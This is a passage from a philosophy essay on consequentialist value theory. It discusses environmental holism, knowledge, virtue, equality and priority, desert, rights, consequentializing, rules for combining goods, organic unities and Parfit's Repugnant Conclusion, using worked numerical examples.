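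Many environmentalists want to protect something other than individual plants and animals. In 1913 Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the United States Forest Service, urged Congress to dam the Hetch Hetchy Valley in Yosemite National Park to supply San Francisco with water. He granted that the valley delighted its few visitors but found the case for the dam "simply overwhelming". John Muir, the founder of the Sierra Club, compared damming it to turning cathedrals into water tanks. Hiller, in *Consequentialism in Environmental Ethics*, finds two ideas in the opposition to Pinchot. One is that the valley itself has value, and the other is that nobody may damage it whatever the consequences. A consequentialist can accept the first idea and still support the dam if the water matters more.

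Hiller then defends what he calls system consequentialism. He defines a system as a whole with interdependent parts, and his standard example is an ecosystem. On his view, the best outcome contains the most systemic good, which we can't find simply by adding up the goods of individuals. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold anticipated this view when he judged conduct by whether it tends to protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the natural community as a whole.

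The philosopher Tom Regan accused Leopold's followers of "environmental fascism", because their principle seemed to favour killing a human being rather than an endangered wildflower. Hiller replies that a system's value depends partly on its members, so an ecosystem with complex, sentient animals is worth more than one that functions the same way without them. On this view, saving the flower instead of the person would reduce the system's total value even if it left the ecosystem healthier.

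The reply avoids Regan's conclusion, but only by giving individuals much of the importance that Leopold gave to the whole. Hiller leaves open how far this takes him from Leopold. A system consequentialist also needs to say what makes an ecosystem good. Most ecologically minded philosophers have given up on stability as the standard, and Hiller admits that an uncontroversial replacement is hard to find. If beetles kill an ancient forest and a thriving grassland takes its place, a holist who has no measure of systemic good can't tell whether the outcome is worse.

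### Knowledge and achievement

Moore had a separate test for knowledge. He imagined someone who spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, though none of it is real. Because the illusion never ends, it never leads to disappointment. Moore judged a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one in which the person's beliefs were true.

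Part of the difference might be that the second universe also contains real scenery and real friends. To allow for that, Moore added a third case, in which the beautiful things exist but the person imagines them without believing that they exist. He thought this was still worse than correctly believing that they exist. The goods outside the person's mind are the same in both cases, so he concluded that true belief itself contributes value.

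The comparison is a problem for hedonists, as is one that Moore drew in 1912. He asked whether a drunkard's delight in smashing crockery could be just as worth having as a full appreciation of *King Lear*, if the two men felt equal pleasure. But neither comparison shows that anything has value apart from welfare. The deluded person is alone in the universe, so whatever the universe lacks is also missing from that person's life. An objective-list theorist will say that the illusion is bad for the person, and that no further value is needed to explain the comparison.

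A better test of whether knowledge has value apart from welfare is a case where the person who learns something seems no better off. Suppose a dying man learns that his late wife never loved him. An objective-list theorist may have to say that the discovery did him some good, even if the pain outweighed it. A pluralist can say that it was simply bad for him, but that the world is in one way better because he died knowing the truth. Neither claim is easy to believe, and some people will conclude that this piece of knowledge had no value at all.

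Ross ranked knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts, and thought that a principle was more valuable the more it explained. That is a sensible answer to anyone who asks whether valuing knowledge for its own sake means we should count grains of sand. But general principles are also much more useful than isolated facts, and a hedonist will suspect that this is why Ross ranked them higher.

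Ross listed four intrinsic goods: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. He could find nothing else that was good in itself, apart from combinations of these. Thomas Hurka thinks he overlooked achievement, which involves having a goal for how the world should be and then realising it, as people do when they write a book or bring up a child. Ross would have found achievement hard to add because it isn't just a state of mind. To achieve her goal, a climber has to reach the summit, not just be sure that she has.

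Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process in which someone competently brings about a result, and that much of its value comes from the difficulty, because overcoming it exercises the will. This explains why climbing a mountain seems to be worth more than taking a cable car to the top, even if the climber and the passenger enjoy the view equally. The standard worry is that pointless tasks can also be difficult. Counting every blade of grass on a large lawn is hard, but few people would think it makes the world better. Someone who shares Bradford's view can accept that the count has a little value and add that a worthwhile result makes an achievement much more valuable.

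Most achievements belong to somebody's life, so an objective-list theorist can count them as welfare. Shared achievements are harder to assign to any one life. The masons who laid the foundations of a medieval cathedral often died long before others finished it. If completing the building was a great achievement, no single mason achieved all of it. A pluralist can count it once, as something the masons did together, but a welfarist has to divide it among them and decide whether a mason's life went better because of work that other people did after his death.

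### Virtue and the hidden-pleasure problem

Ross argued that virtue is valuable in itself by comparing two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure. People in one world act from good motives, such as the desire to do their duty or to spare others pain, while people in the other act from bad motives. Ross thought the virtuous world was better, and that virtue must explain the difference because pleasure couldn't.

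Hedonists doubt that readers can hold the pleasure equal. Virtuous people usually make each other happier, so when we prefer their world, we may be responding to extra pleasure that Ross told us to leave out. Ross answered that not all pain comes from what people do, so we can suppose that the virtuous world has much more disease, which cancels the happiness that virtue brings. A hedonist can reply that virtuous people would look after the sick and be more likely to find cures, so their world would probably be happier in the long run.

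Even if Ross stipulated that the totals are equal over all of time, readers would still judge the case using what they have learned over a lifetime, that kind neighbours are good to have and cruel ones are not. This is a general weakness in the method of isolation, which both Moore and Ross relied on to judge a thing's intrinsic value by imagining it apart from everything else.

Suppose two castaways on separate islands each have an hour to live, and nobody will ever learn how they spent it. One happily hopes that her old rivals are flourishing. The other gets exactly as much pleasure from picturing his neighbours' houses on fire. Neither her goodwill nor his malice can affect anyone else. If her hour still seems better than his, the judgement is harder to explain by a hidden difference in pleasure than it might be with Ross's worlds. A hedonist can still say that we disapprove of malice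 out of habit, even when it is harmless.

Habit can also distort the judgement in the other direction. Moore complained that people ask what use a good thing is and, if it has none, conclude that it can't be good. Someone who has spent years comparing medical programmes may find it hard to see any value in an unvisited forest, and this reaction is no more trustworthy than a nature lover's. So the method is most convincing when a judgement survives several different ways of removing the useful effects. The preference for the kindly castaway does fairly well by this standard, while the preference for unseen beauty does much worse.

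### How much virtue is worth

Ross put virtue far above everything else on his list. He wrote that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". This implies that a world with a great deal of pain could be better than one with a great deal of pleasure, merely because people in the happy world had committed one more minor sin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls this "hard to believe".

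Hurka has a more modest theory, on which virtue is having the right attitudes to other goods and evils. He begins with basic goods such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement. Loving one of these for its own sake is a further good, and so is hating an evil such as someone's pain. Loving an evil, as a sadist does, is bad. The same rule applies to the attitudes themselves, so loving another person's kindness is also good. A consequentialist can count all these attitudes when ranking outcomes, along with the goods and evils they are directed at.

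Hurka also holds that an attitude always has less value than its object. Compassion shows why this is plausible. Suppose a man's pain has a value of −10 and his friend's compassion for him has a value of 3. The total is −7, so it would be better if there were neither pain nor compassion. If the compassion had a value of 12, the total would be 2, and a consequentialist could have reason to hurt people so that their friends would feel compassion.

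Limiting the value of each attitude doesn't quite solve the problem. If five friends each feel compassion worth 3, together they add 15, and the man's pain again seems to have improved the world. To avoid this, a pluralist has to keep the combined value of everyone's compassion below the badness of the pain.

Hurka's theory also applies to the dying woman with her finger on the button. If plants have no value in themselves, the theory implies that her indifference to them isn't a failure to love something good. A welfarist who wants to condemn her character needs another reason, such as the harm that people like her tend to do when others are around to suffer it.

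## Can equality, desert and rights be counted as parts of an outcome?

Equality is harder to count than a forest, because it is a relation between lives rather than a thing. Desert links how well people fare with what they have done, and rights concern how people treat one another. Consequentialists look only at outcomes, but they use the word broadly, to include who has how much, who earned it and who did what to whom. They can therefore at least try to put a value on these facts, despite critics' common complaint that they must overlook equality, desert and rights.

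### Fifty years each

Suppose a city must choose between two futures. In one, everybody gets 50 happy years. In the other, 75% of people live happily to 70 and the other 25% die at 30, for an average of 60 years (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30). If every happy year adds the same amount of welfare, a utilitarian prefers the unequal future, because among 1,000 people it contains 10,000 more happy years. Many people still prefer the equal one. Caviola and Greene report in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that people may favour a world with equal welfare over an unequal one with a higher average.

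Parfit called people telic egalitarians if they think inequality makes an outcome worse in itself. Other egalitarians object only to the injustices that produce inequality, so they don't object to a gap that arises by pure luck. A consequentialist who wants to count equality when ranking outcomes needs the telic view and a way to measure inequality. One simple measure is the average gap between two people picked at random. In the unequal future, two such people have a 37.5% chance of belonging to different groups, whose lifespans differ by 40 years, so the average gap is 15 years. An egalitarian who subtracts this gap from the average lifespan values the unequal future at 45 and the equal one at 50.

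In a third future, everybody dies at 30. There is no inequality, so a telic egalitarian has to say that this future is in one way better than the unequal one, even though three quarters of the people lose forty years and nobody gains anything. This is the levelling-down objection. Temkin accepts the implication. He thinks that if only some people are blind, blinding everyone else would remove one bad thing about the world but would still be a terrible thing to do, because equality is not all that matters. The scoring above gives the third future 30, well below 45. Temkin also rejects the Slogan, the "better for someone" principle that gives the objection much of its force.

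That is a fair answer, but a person can give up the principle and still see nothing good about the early deaths. Temkin's reassurance that other things matter also depends on how much weight inequality gets. Suppose only a tenth of the people live to 70 and the rest die at 30. The average is 34 and the average gap is 7.2, so the score is 26.8. If the lucky tenth died at 30 too, the score would be 30, so our egalitarian thinks that would be better overall. She could give the gap less weight, but on this measure she prefers fifty years each only if she multiplies the gap by more than two thirds. With any such weight, she will favour levelling down overall when the better-off group is small enough.

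A consequentialist who values equality could switch to one of the inequality measures devised by the economist Anthony Atkinson. She can combine these with average welfare so that extra welfare for anyone always improves the outcome. But for a population of fixed size, someone who didn't care about inequality and only gave extra weight to helping the badly off might then rank outcomes exactly as she does.

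### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They value an outcome by adding up *f(w)* for everyone in it, where *w* is a person's welfare and *f* always rises with *w*, but by less and less. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian would give extra weight to a miserable castaway's welfare even if she were the only person in the world.

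This lets prioritarians remain welfarists even on the strict definition, since they value only people's welfare. They also escape the levelling-down objection. They see nothing good about cutting lives short at 30, because it removes years that had some value and puts nothing in their place.

Prioritarians prefer fifty years each only if the weights fall quickly enough. Moving from the unequal future to the equal one gives one person the years from 30 to 50 for every three people who lose the years from 50 to 70, so the earlier years must count, on average, for more than three times as much as the later ones. If years after 50 count for a quarter as much as earlier years, the unequal future is worth 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 30 = 48.75 per person, just below the equal future's 50. If they count for half as much, it is worth 52.5, and prioritarians prefer it, as utilitarians do.

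Choosing the weights is hard because, as Nebel and Stefánsson showed, a seemingly reasonable dislike of small inequalities can commit a prioritarian to an extreme dislike of large ones. Suppose a prioritarian would refuse, at every level of welfare, to make one of two equally well-off people 10 units worse off so that the other could be 11 units better off. Then the 11 units above any level must count for less than the 10 units below it, so the weight on a unit falls by more than one eleventh for every 21 units of welfare. These falls compound, so all the units anyone could ever gain count for no more than 231 units at the starting weight, while a loss of 168 units counts for at least 240. She must therefore refuse to make one person 168 units worse off, however much the other would gain. Nebel and Stefánsson found that the most commonly defended kind of egalitarian has the same problem.

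She can reply that she doesn't have the original preference at every level. Someone who counts all years after 50 equally, for example, would accept the trade between two people who are both well above 50. But then she has to give up the view that inequality among the well off is also slightly bad.

Prioritarians also face a problem when there is only one person to consider. A woman will be well off if a fair coin lands heads and badly off if it lands tails. She can arrange to receive either 12 extra units of welfare on heads or 8 on tails. Her expected gain is 6 units if she chooses the benefit on heads and 4 if she chooses the benefit on tails. A prioritarian who counts benefits double when she is badly off should want her to choose the benefit on tails, although this gives her worse prospects and helps nobody else. He can reply that what matters is how badly her life might actually go.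 Still, it is odd to show concern for her by choosing what she would be unwise to choose for herself.

A utilitarian can reach many of the same verdicts as a prioritarian without giving extra weight to the worse off. An extra hour of happiness may benefit a miserable person more than a cheerful one, in which case helping the miserable person produces more welfare. To disagree with this utilitarian at all, a prioritarian needs to say what makes two amounts of welfare equal. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, says that prioritarians have increasingly done this using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale based on preferences between gambles. She points out that this produces an entirely different theory from one that takes amounts of welfare as basic, with different arguments for and against it.

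### Do people treat welfare like money?

Utilitarians have long had their own reason to favor equal shares of money, since a hundred dollars does more for a homeless person than for a billionaire. Someone used to this reasoning might also give less weight to welfare itself when it goes to people who already have a lot of it, but the amount of welfare already reflects how much good the money did.

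In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) report two studies in which people judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. Changes at the high end affected their judgements less than changes at the low end. People also rated the utility of the outcomes for individuals, then judged the distributions again with each person's share described by its utility rating instead of by dollars or years. The ratings already allowed for the declining value of money and years, so a utilitarian would expect no further decline. But people discounted the high end just as much as before.

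For example, suppose someone rates a life of 30 years at 50 points, 50 years at 75 and 70 years at 90. The step from 30 years to 50 is worth 25 points, and the step from 50 to 70 is worth 15. If she then treats those 15 points as less important because they go to someone already at 75, she has discounted the later years twice. Greene and Baron concluded that people apply a sensible rule of thumb too broadly, and that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarianism.

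In one of their experiments, people were also averse to risk when the stakes of a gamble were utilities. This supports their explanation, since a concern for fairness between people wouldn't make anyone cautious about a gamble on one person's welfare. But an egalitarian could say that the extra discount is what we should expect if people think inequality of welfare is bad, since they should then react to it when a researcher describes it in units of welfare. Confusion and egalitarian conviction explain the other results about equally well, and the gambles favour confusion only slightly.

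Readers may also misinterpret the numbers in such examples. Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, argues that we have no good reason to think that equal steps on a welfare scale stand for equal amounts of welfare. People asked to rate loudness, for instance, use a scale closer to a logarithmic one. Wodak discusses an example of Crisp's in which two groups of equal size have either 50 each, or 10 and 90. Crisp stipulated that the totals are the same, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either outcome. But readers may imagine lives whose totals differ. On one curve that Wodak draws, the lives they imagine at 10 and 90 contain 88.75 units of actual welfare between them, and the two lives at 50 contain 130. A reader who prefers the equal outcome would then be unknowingly choosing the one with more total welfare, as a utilitarian would.

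This is a problem for egalitarians who rely on such examples, but it also weakens Greene and Baron's diagnosis. If the high end of their subjects' ratings was compressed or stretched, we can't tell whether a second discount was a mistake.

A case without numbers avoids much of this trouble. Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one unhealthy child. The family can move to a city where the unhealthy child can get treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child will flourish. Although Nagel supposed that the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city, many people still feel some pull towards the city. They aren't misreading a scale, though they may doubt that the healthy child really has more to gain. Caviola and Greene say that psychology can cast doubt on certain intuitive arguments against utilitarianism but cannot show that the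 theory is correct.

### What people deserve

A fire burns both the arsonist who started it and a passer-by who tried to put it out. They are in equal pain, but there is only one dose of painkiller. Utilitarians who look only at the two patients can toss a coin, and so can egalitarians and prioritarians, since neither patient is worse off than the other. Most people, though, would give the dose to the passer-by.

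Fred Feldman proposed adjusting the value of pleasure and pain by how far people deserve them. On his view, a pleasure is better if the person deserves it and less good if she deserves something bad. A pain is worse if the person deserves to do well and less bad if she deserves the pain. So if the dose would spare either patient 10 units of pain, a consequentialist might count the relief as 12 for the passer-by and 5 for the arsonist.

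Shelly Kagan developed a more elaborate account in *The Geometry of Desert*. In his basic picture, each person deserves a certain level of welfare, and the outcome improves as the person rises toward that level and gets worse as they rise past it. If the arsonist deserves a welfare level of 20 and already has 50, giving him 10 more makes the outcome worse even though it leaves nobody worse off. Kagan also considers comparative desert, which concerns how people fare relative to one another. If everyone has less than they deserve, it may still matter whether the saints fall short by more than the sinners.

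Feldman's kind of adjustment can satisfy the Pareto principle, while Kagan's picture can violate it. Past crimes are the same in every future we can now bring about, so we can treat Feldman's kind of adjustment as a fixed multiplier on each person's welfare. As long as every multiplier is above zero, a change that benefits everyone still improves the outcome. On Kagan's picture, if everyone already has more than they deserve, a further benefit to everyone makes the outcome worse.

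Consequentialists who count desert must also decide how low a person's deserved level of welfare can be. Some think wrongdoers deserve less happiness than others but never deserve to suffer. Retributivists think some people deserve to suffer, so their pain can improve an outcome even if it deters nobody. Caviola and Greene report that some people prefer that wrongdoers suffer even when this lowers total welfare and brings society no further benefit.

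Sceptics about free will think that nobody deserves any of this. The arsonist acted as he did because of his character and his situation. He didn't choose the character he was born with, and if he later changed it, he did so because of the character he had then, so all his choices ultimately depend on things he didn't choose. If this means that he could not deserve to fare worse than the passer-by, their adjustments should be equal and the theory becomes ordinary utilitarianism again. The sceptic can still support prisons that protect people, and can still give the painkiller to the passer-by if that would encourage bravery.

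The argument is strongest against desert that depends on blame. Feldman argued that people can deserve things without being responsible for anything. For example, customers poisoned by a restaurant's food deserve an apology and compensation. A sceptic could accept this kind of desert and count undeserved misfortune as especially bad, while refusing to discount the arsonist's pain. But then the theory no longer supports the verdict about the fire that made desert attractive, unless the passer-by has some other claim.

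### Rights as goals

In his 1979 attack on welfarism, Sen imagined a rich, healthy and cheerful dreamer and a poor, ill and morose policeman who enjoys torturing people. Without torture, their welfare levels are 10 and 4. If the policeman tortures the dreamer, they are 8 and 7, so total welfare rises from 14 to 15 and is also more equal. In another paper from the same year, Sen compared torture with a redistribution that leads to the same welfare levels. In terms of the dreamer and the policeman, the comparison looks like this:

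| | Neither tax nor torture | Tax on the dreamer | Torture of the dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer's welfare | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Policeman's welfare | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **14** | **15** | **15** |

A welfarist has to rank the tax and the torture equally, because each person is as well off in one as in the other. So if she thinks the tax would improve things, she must think the torture would too. Sen concluded that we need information about more than welfare, including whether anyone's rights have been violated.

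Wodak doubts that readers manage to imagine a torture that harms its victim by only 2 units, and this may explain much of our reaction. An example without agony avoids this problem. Suppose a landlord secretly reads a tenant's diary, enjoys it and never tells anyone. The tenant never finds out, and nothing in her experience changes. A hedonist must say that the outcome has improved slightly, but many people will think it has got worse. An objective-list theorist could say that the loss of privacy is bad for the tenant, so the example counts more clearly against hedonism than against welfarism in general.

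In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Sen proposed goal rights systems, in which the fulfilment of rights is one of the goals, so violations make an outcome worse in themselves. In his main example, a racist gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali at an isolated spot. His friend Donna wants to warn him, but she can find out where he has gone only by breaking into Charles's room and reading a message there. The police won't help her. If the gang is big enough and enjoys violence enough, total welfare might be higher if the beating happens. If respecting rights means never violating one, Donna may not break in. Someone who accepts a goal rights system can say that she should, because the beating is a much worse violation than the break-in.

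A consequentialist might weigh rights violations against happiness and other goods or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, rank them ahead of every other kind of harm. Under that ranking, no amount of happiness could justify violating a right, but preventing a greater number of violations still could.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick objected to treating rights violations as bad outcomes to be minimised. If the aim is to minimise violations, we should sometimes commit one. Suppose a mob will kill people and burn buildings in part of a town unless the authorities punish someone for a crime, and the only person they can punish is innocent. Framing him would violate his rights but prevent many other violations. Nozick called the view that we should do this a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought rights limit what we may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal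 of having fewer violations.

The encyclopedia shows how hard it is to avoid the problem by changing the values. In a standard case, five patients will die unless each gets an organ, and a doctor could secretly save them by killing a sixth person who came in for routine tests. Suppose each death has a value of −1 and each killing adds another −10. Operating then has a value of −11 and letting the five die has a value of −5, so the doctor should not operate. But suppose the five need organs because somebody tried to murder them. If they die, there will be five killings, with a total value of −55. Operating still has a value of −11, so by the same values the doctor should now kill the sixth person, and giving each killing a more negative value would only widen the gap.

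Most people approve of Donna's break-in, which supports Sen, and are horrified by the operation, which supports Nozick. A consequentialist who counts rights violations can explain why Donna should act and why a murder is worse than a fatal accident, but not why the doctor must refuse to commit one murder when that would prevent five.

### Promoting and honouring

People who think the doctor must refuse usually think that a value should be honoured rather than promoted. Promoting respect for life means bringing about as much of it as possible, whoever shows it, while honouring it means showing it in one's own conduct, even if other people then show less. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, argues that honouring a value really means promoting something else. The doctor who honours respect for life is in effect promoting the doctor's *own* respect for life, a good defined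 by reference to one particular agent. Pettit calls a theory consequentialist only if it gives everybody the same aim, so on this definition a theory of honouring isn't consequentialist.

Pettit also has an unusually broad view of what an act brings about. Besides causal effects, he includes things like breaking a promise, and the respect I give you when I act out of a respectful attitude. This lets a consequentialist count much more of what critics care about. But respect counted in this way is still something to promote, and the operation might increase the total amount of respect.

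Other philosophers let the value of an outcome depend on who is judging it. The outcome with the operation can then be worse from the doctor's position, because it includes a killing by him, but better from an observer's, because it includes fewer killings. Each agent maximises value from their own position. This gives the right answer in the case of the five murder victims, but not if the doctor was the one who tried to murder them, because operating would then reduce his own killings from five to one. To forbid the operation in that case, these philosophers also have to count the outcome as especially bad from the doctor's position *at the time of the operation*.

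Sen defended judgements that depend on position by comparing them with judgements of beauty. Mount Everest may be beautiful from the south and not from the east, and both can be objective facts. Donald Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, replied that people on two sides of the mountain see different things, because different patterns of light reach their eyes. But if a boy breaks his leg, his father and a neighbour are judging the same broken leg. It makes sense to say that the father ought to care more, but it is much less clear that the accident is worse from his position.

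Regan's main complaint about value from a position is that it can't explain why acts are right, which is what consequentialists want value to do. He didn't claim that it is incoherent. A nurse might agree that the doctor acted rightly in refusing to operate but think, from her own position, that his refusal led to the worse outcome. If value without qualification is value from her position, she has to regard his ranking of the outcomes as mistaken, so she can't use it to explain why he was right. She might call the outcome good in the sense that he was supposed to bring it about, but that would only repeat that he was right.

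### Can any theory become a ranking?

The doctor's ranking is an example of what philosophers call consequentializing. A philosopher starts with any moral theory and ranks outcomes so that the options the theory permits in each choice always lead to the best ones. If the theory forbids lying, every outcome in which the agent is now telling a lie goes at the bottom. If it requires parents to favour their own children, each parent gets a different ranking. An agent who maximises value according to the new ranking will do exactly what the original theory requires.

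Some philosophers think that this works for every plausible moral theory. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argued that it doesn't, at least if consequentialism means maximising the good. He argued that a consequentialist theory must meet three conditions. It must give every agent the same ranking, which rules out egoism and the doctor's special concern about his own killings. It must always leave at least one permissible option, which rules out theories on which every available option can be wrong. The third condition, which he called dominance, is roughly that the theory's verdicts in different choices must fit into one order. This rules out theories that require *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*.

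Ordinary moral judgements can be hard to fit into one ranking even when they don't form a circle. In Joe Horton's example, two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both, but would lose both arms either way. It seems permissible to stay outside, because the sacrifice is so great, and saving both children is also permissible. But going in and saving only one seems wrong, since saving the other would require no further sacrifice. If permissible options are the best ones, then staying outside is better than saving one child. But if the second child is out of reach, the passer-by may either stay outside or save the first, so these two outcomes must be equally good, and no single ranking can include both judgements.

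Someone who wants to consequentialize a moral view can describe outcomes more finely. Leaving a child to die when saving her would have required no extra sacrifice is then a different outcome from leaving a child who was out of reach. The same method can accommodate many other awkward verdicts, and ranking outcomes separately for each agent and each moment accommodates more. But with every such allowance, the claim that we should bring about the best outcome rules out less, until it is compatible with any ethical view. The encyclopedia similarly points out that calling a theory consequentialist means little if every theory can be a form of consequentialism.

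The rewriting may still be useful for comparing theories in a common format. But it can't give anyone a reason to accept a verdict, because it starts from the verdicts and derives the ranking from them. A consequentialist who wants the ranking to guide her has to decide how good the outcomes are before she knows what she ought to do.

Equality and desert can meet this requirement. We can ask whether it is bad that some people die at 30 while others live to 70, or that the arsonist prospers while the passer-by suffers, even if nobody can do anything about it. We can also be sorry to learn of a murder in a distant country, and sorrier than we would be about a fatal accident, so we can judge a rights violation bad without first deciding what anyone should do. But someone in that distant country who heard about the five murder victims would have no reason to hope for five killings instead of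 one merely because the doctor would commit the single killing. If violations count in this impartial way, and nothing else about the operation makes it worse, the doctor ought to operate. Anyone who can't accept that has reason to question the claim that we ought always to bring about the best outcome, rather than the list of goods.

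## How can several goods be combined into one ranking?

The pluralist on the city council added the forest's value to the value of everything else, so her objective was *V = W + N*. Adding is the simplest way to combine goods, but there are others, so two people can agree about which goods count and still make different choices.

Suppose the city owns an ancient forest and has to decide how much of it to cut down. Selling the timber would pay for clinics and housing. The amounts in this example are invented.

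| Plan | Welfare | Forest left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Fell all | 100 | 0 |
| Fell most | 80 | 40 |
| Fell none | 20 | 120 |

### Four rules

A weighted sum gives each good a fixed exchange rate. If a unit of forest is worth *k* units of welfare, however much forest remains, a plan scores *W + kF*, where *W* is welfare and *F* is the amount of forest left. The best plan is to fell none of the forest when *k* is 1, most of it when *k* is between 0.5 and 0.75, and all of it when *k* is below 0.5.

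Many people would want the rate to change, because losing the last ancient forest seems worse than losing one of a thousand. We could say that the first 40 units of forest are worth 40, the next 40 worth 20, the next 40 worth 10, and so on. The total approaches 80 but never reaches it. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, discussed a view that puts this kind of limit on the value of adding happy people. He objected that no such limit could apply to suffering, since one more wretched life is just as bad however many there already are. A limit is easier to accept for forests, though it means the council can't value its own forest without knowing how many others exist.

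A third rule multiplies the goods, which favours a balance between them. It also gives a plan with no forest a score of zero, however well people's lives go, and it turns two evils into a good, since −10 times −10 is 100. So multiplication is a poor rule for whole outcomes. It works better where one thing changes the value of another, as in Feldman's view that a pleasure is worth more if the person deserves it.

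The last rule is lexical priority, under which any amount of one good outranks every amount of another. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If welfare comes first, the forest matters only when two outcomes contain equal welfare. John Stuart Mill is often read as ranking intellectual pleasures above bodily ones in this way.

| Rule | Fell all | Fell most | Fell none | Best to worst |
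|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *k* = 1 | 100 | 120 | 140 | none, most, all |
| Diminishing value of forest | 100 | 120 | 90 | most, all, none |
| Product | 0 | 3,200 | 2,400 | most, none, all |
| Welfare first | 100 | 80 | 20 | all, most, none |

The four rules give four different rankings, but a weighted sum could produce any of them with a suitable weight. At *k* = 0.4, for example, the plans score 100, 96 and 68, the same order as putting welfare first. The rules still differ when the amounts change. A forest of 1,000 units is worth 400 units of welfare at *k* = 0.4 and just under 80 with diminishing value, but if welfare comes first, it can't outweigh even one unit of welfare.

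Lexical priority also has a practical problem. Almost every decision has some chance of affecting somebody's welfare, so a good that can only break ties in welfare will hardly ever affect the ranking.

### Wholes and parts

These rules all start from a separate amount of each good. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore warned that we can't assume a whole is worth the sum of its parts. He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from that sum. His example was the awareness of something beautiful. Suppose a painting that nobody sees is worth 1, and being conscious, say of a blank wall, is also worth 1. Someone's awareness of the painting might then be worth 50 rather than 2.

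He insisted that the painting itself is still worth only 1 when somebody looks at it. The extra value belongs to the whole, just as two stones make a pair although neither stone is a pair. The painting also isn't merely a means to the 50. We can imagine a different means producing the same good, but awareness of this painting can't exist without the painting.

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes a case where adding values gives an implausible answer. Suppose one man's suffering has a value of −10 and another man's pleasure in watching it has a value of 4. The sum is −6, so the pleasure seems to have improved things. Most people would say it made them no better, and probably worse. Moore thought that a crime and its punishment, by contrast, could together be less bad than the sum of their values. If a crime has a value of −20 and the criminal's later suffering has a value of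 −5, the two together might have a value of −15 rather than −25, because the suffering is a fitting response to the crime.

Defenders of adding can explain away some examples. A life that keeps getting better may seem preferable to one that keeps getting worse, even if the good and bad days add up to the same total. But hope is pleasant and decline is frightening, so the totals may not really be the same. For the cruel spectator, they can reply that only being pleased *about something* is good or bad, because "being pleased" alone is too thin a description to assign a value to. The spectator's pleasure then goes into the sum as, say, −4, for a total of −14.

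This lets us keep adding values, but only by building the relation between the pleasure and the suffering into one of the items. Someone still has to judge the combination before assigning it a number. Organic unities therefore rule out a plain sum of goods valued separately, but they don't rule out consequentialism, since one can rank whole outcomes without adding up their parts. A consequentialist who does this, however, can no longer work out the value of an unfamiliar outcome from a short list of goods with fixed values.

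### Counting knowledge twice

Adding can also go wrong when the same value is counted under two headings. Suppose a city can build either an observatory, which would give astronomers knowledge worth 15, or a swimming pool, which would give people enjoyment worth 20. An objective-list theorist enters the 15 under *W* and a pluralist enters it under *N*, but both choose the pool. Someone attracted to both views might enter 15 under both, get 30 and choose the observatory, without having found any new reason to build it.

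Two entries for knowledge aren't always a mistake, since one can believe that knowledge is good for the astronomer and also makes the world better in a way that benefits nobody. But each of these claims needs its own number. If 15 was her estimate of everything good about the knowledge, she has to divide it, perhaps into 10 for the astronomer and 5 for the world. To find the second number, she can imagine a case like that of the dying man who learned that his wife never loved him, and ask how much value is left if the knowledge doesn't benefit the person who has it.

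Usefulness can lead to the same error less visibly. If the council funds research that leads to a vaccine, the lives it saves already count as welfare. A pluralist who valued knowledge highly because of everything science has done for people will count those lives again. Organic unities carry a similar risk. If seeing the painting is worth 50 in total, that figure already includes the 1 for the painting.

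### The best things in life

Lexical priority looked too extreme as a rule for forests and clinics, but it may be more plausible when the higher good is something like love or art. Parfit used it against what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. This conclusion is hard to avoid if we just add up welfare. Ten billion people at a level of 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, and 2 trillion people at a level of 1 have twice as much.

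Parfit imagined the people in the larger world as much simpler beings than us, with slight pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun. They have no art, science, deep friendships or achievements. He held that each of these lives is good and that each one added improves the world by an amount that doesn't shrink, but that no number of them would be better than many people living the best human lives.

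This is weaker than the rule that put welfare first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* credits James Griffin with distinguishing "trumping", where any amount of one good outranks every amount of another, from "discontinuity", where enough of one good outranks every amount of another. Parfit needs only discontinuity, so he doesn't have to say that one hour of friendship outweighs everything the simple beings enjoy.

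The standard objection uses a long series of worlds. In the first, 10 billion people live at a welfare level of 100. In each later world, the population doubles and the level falls by one, until it reaches 1. Each world seems better than the one before, because a tiny loss in quality of life comes with a huge gain in population. If "better than" is transitive, the last world is better than the first.

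A defender of lexical priority seems to need a cut-off to stop the slide. She might say that 10 billion lives at 60 are better than any number of lives at 59. But it is hard to believe that such a small difference could matter so much, and Chang considers a single breaking point implausible if the steps are small enough (*How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*).

Parfit answered that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the less successful writer is clearly worse than being the more successful one. So "not worse than" isn't transitive, and a series of steps can lead to a worse outcome even though no single step made things worse. Parfit thought that neighbouring worlds in the series would be, at most, "imprecisely equally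 good". Chang's solution is similar, but she thinks that some neighbouring worlds stand in a distinct relation, which she calls parity, and that we may not know exactly where the zone of parity begins or ends.

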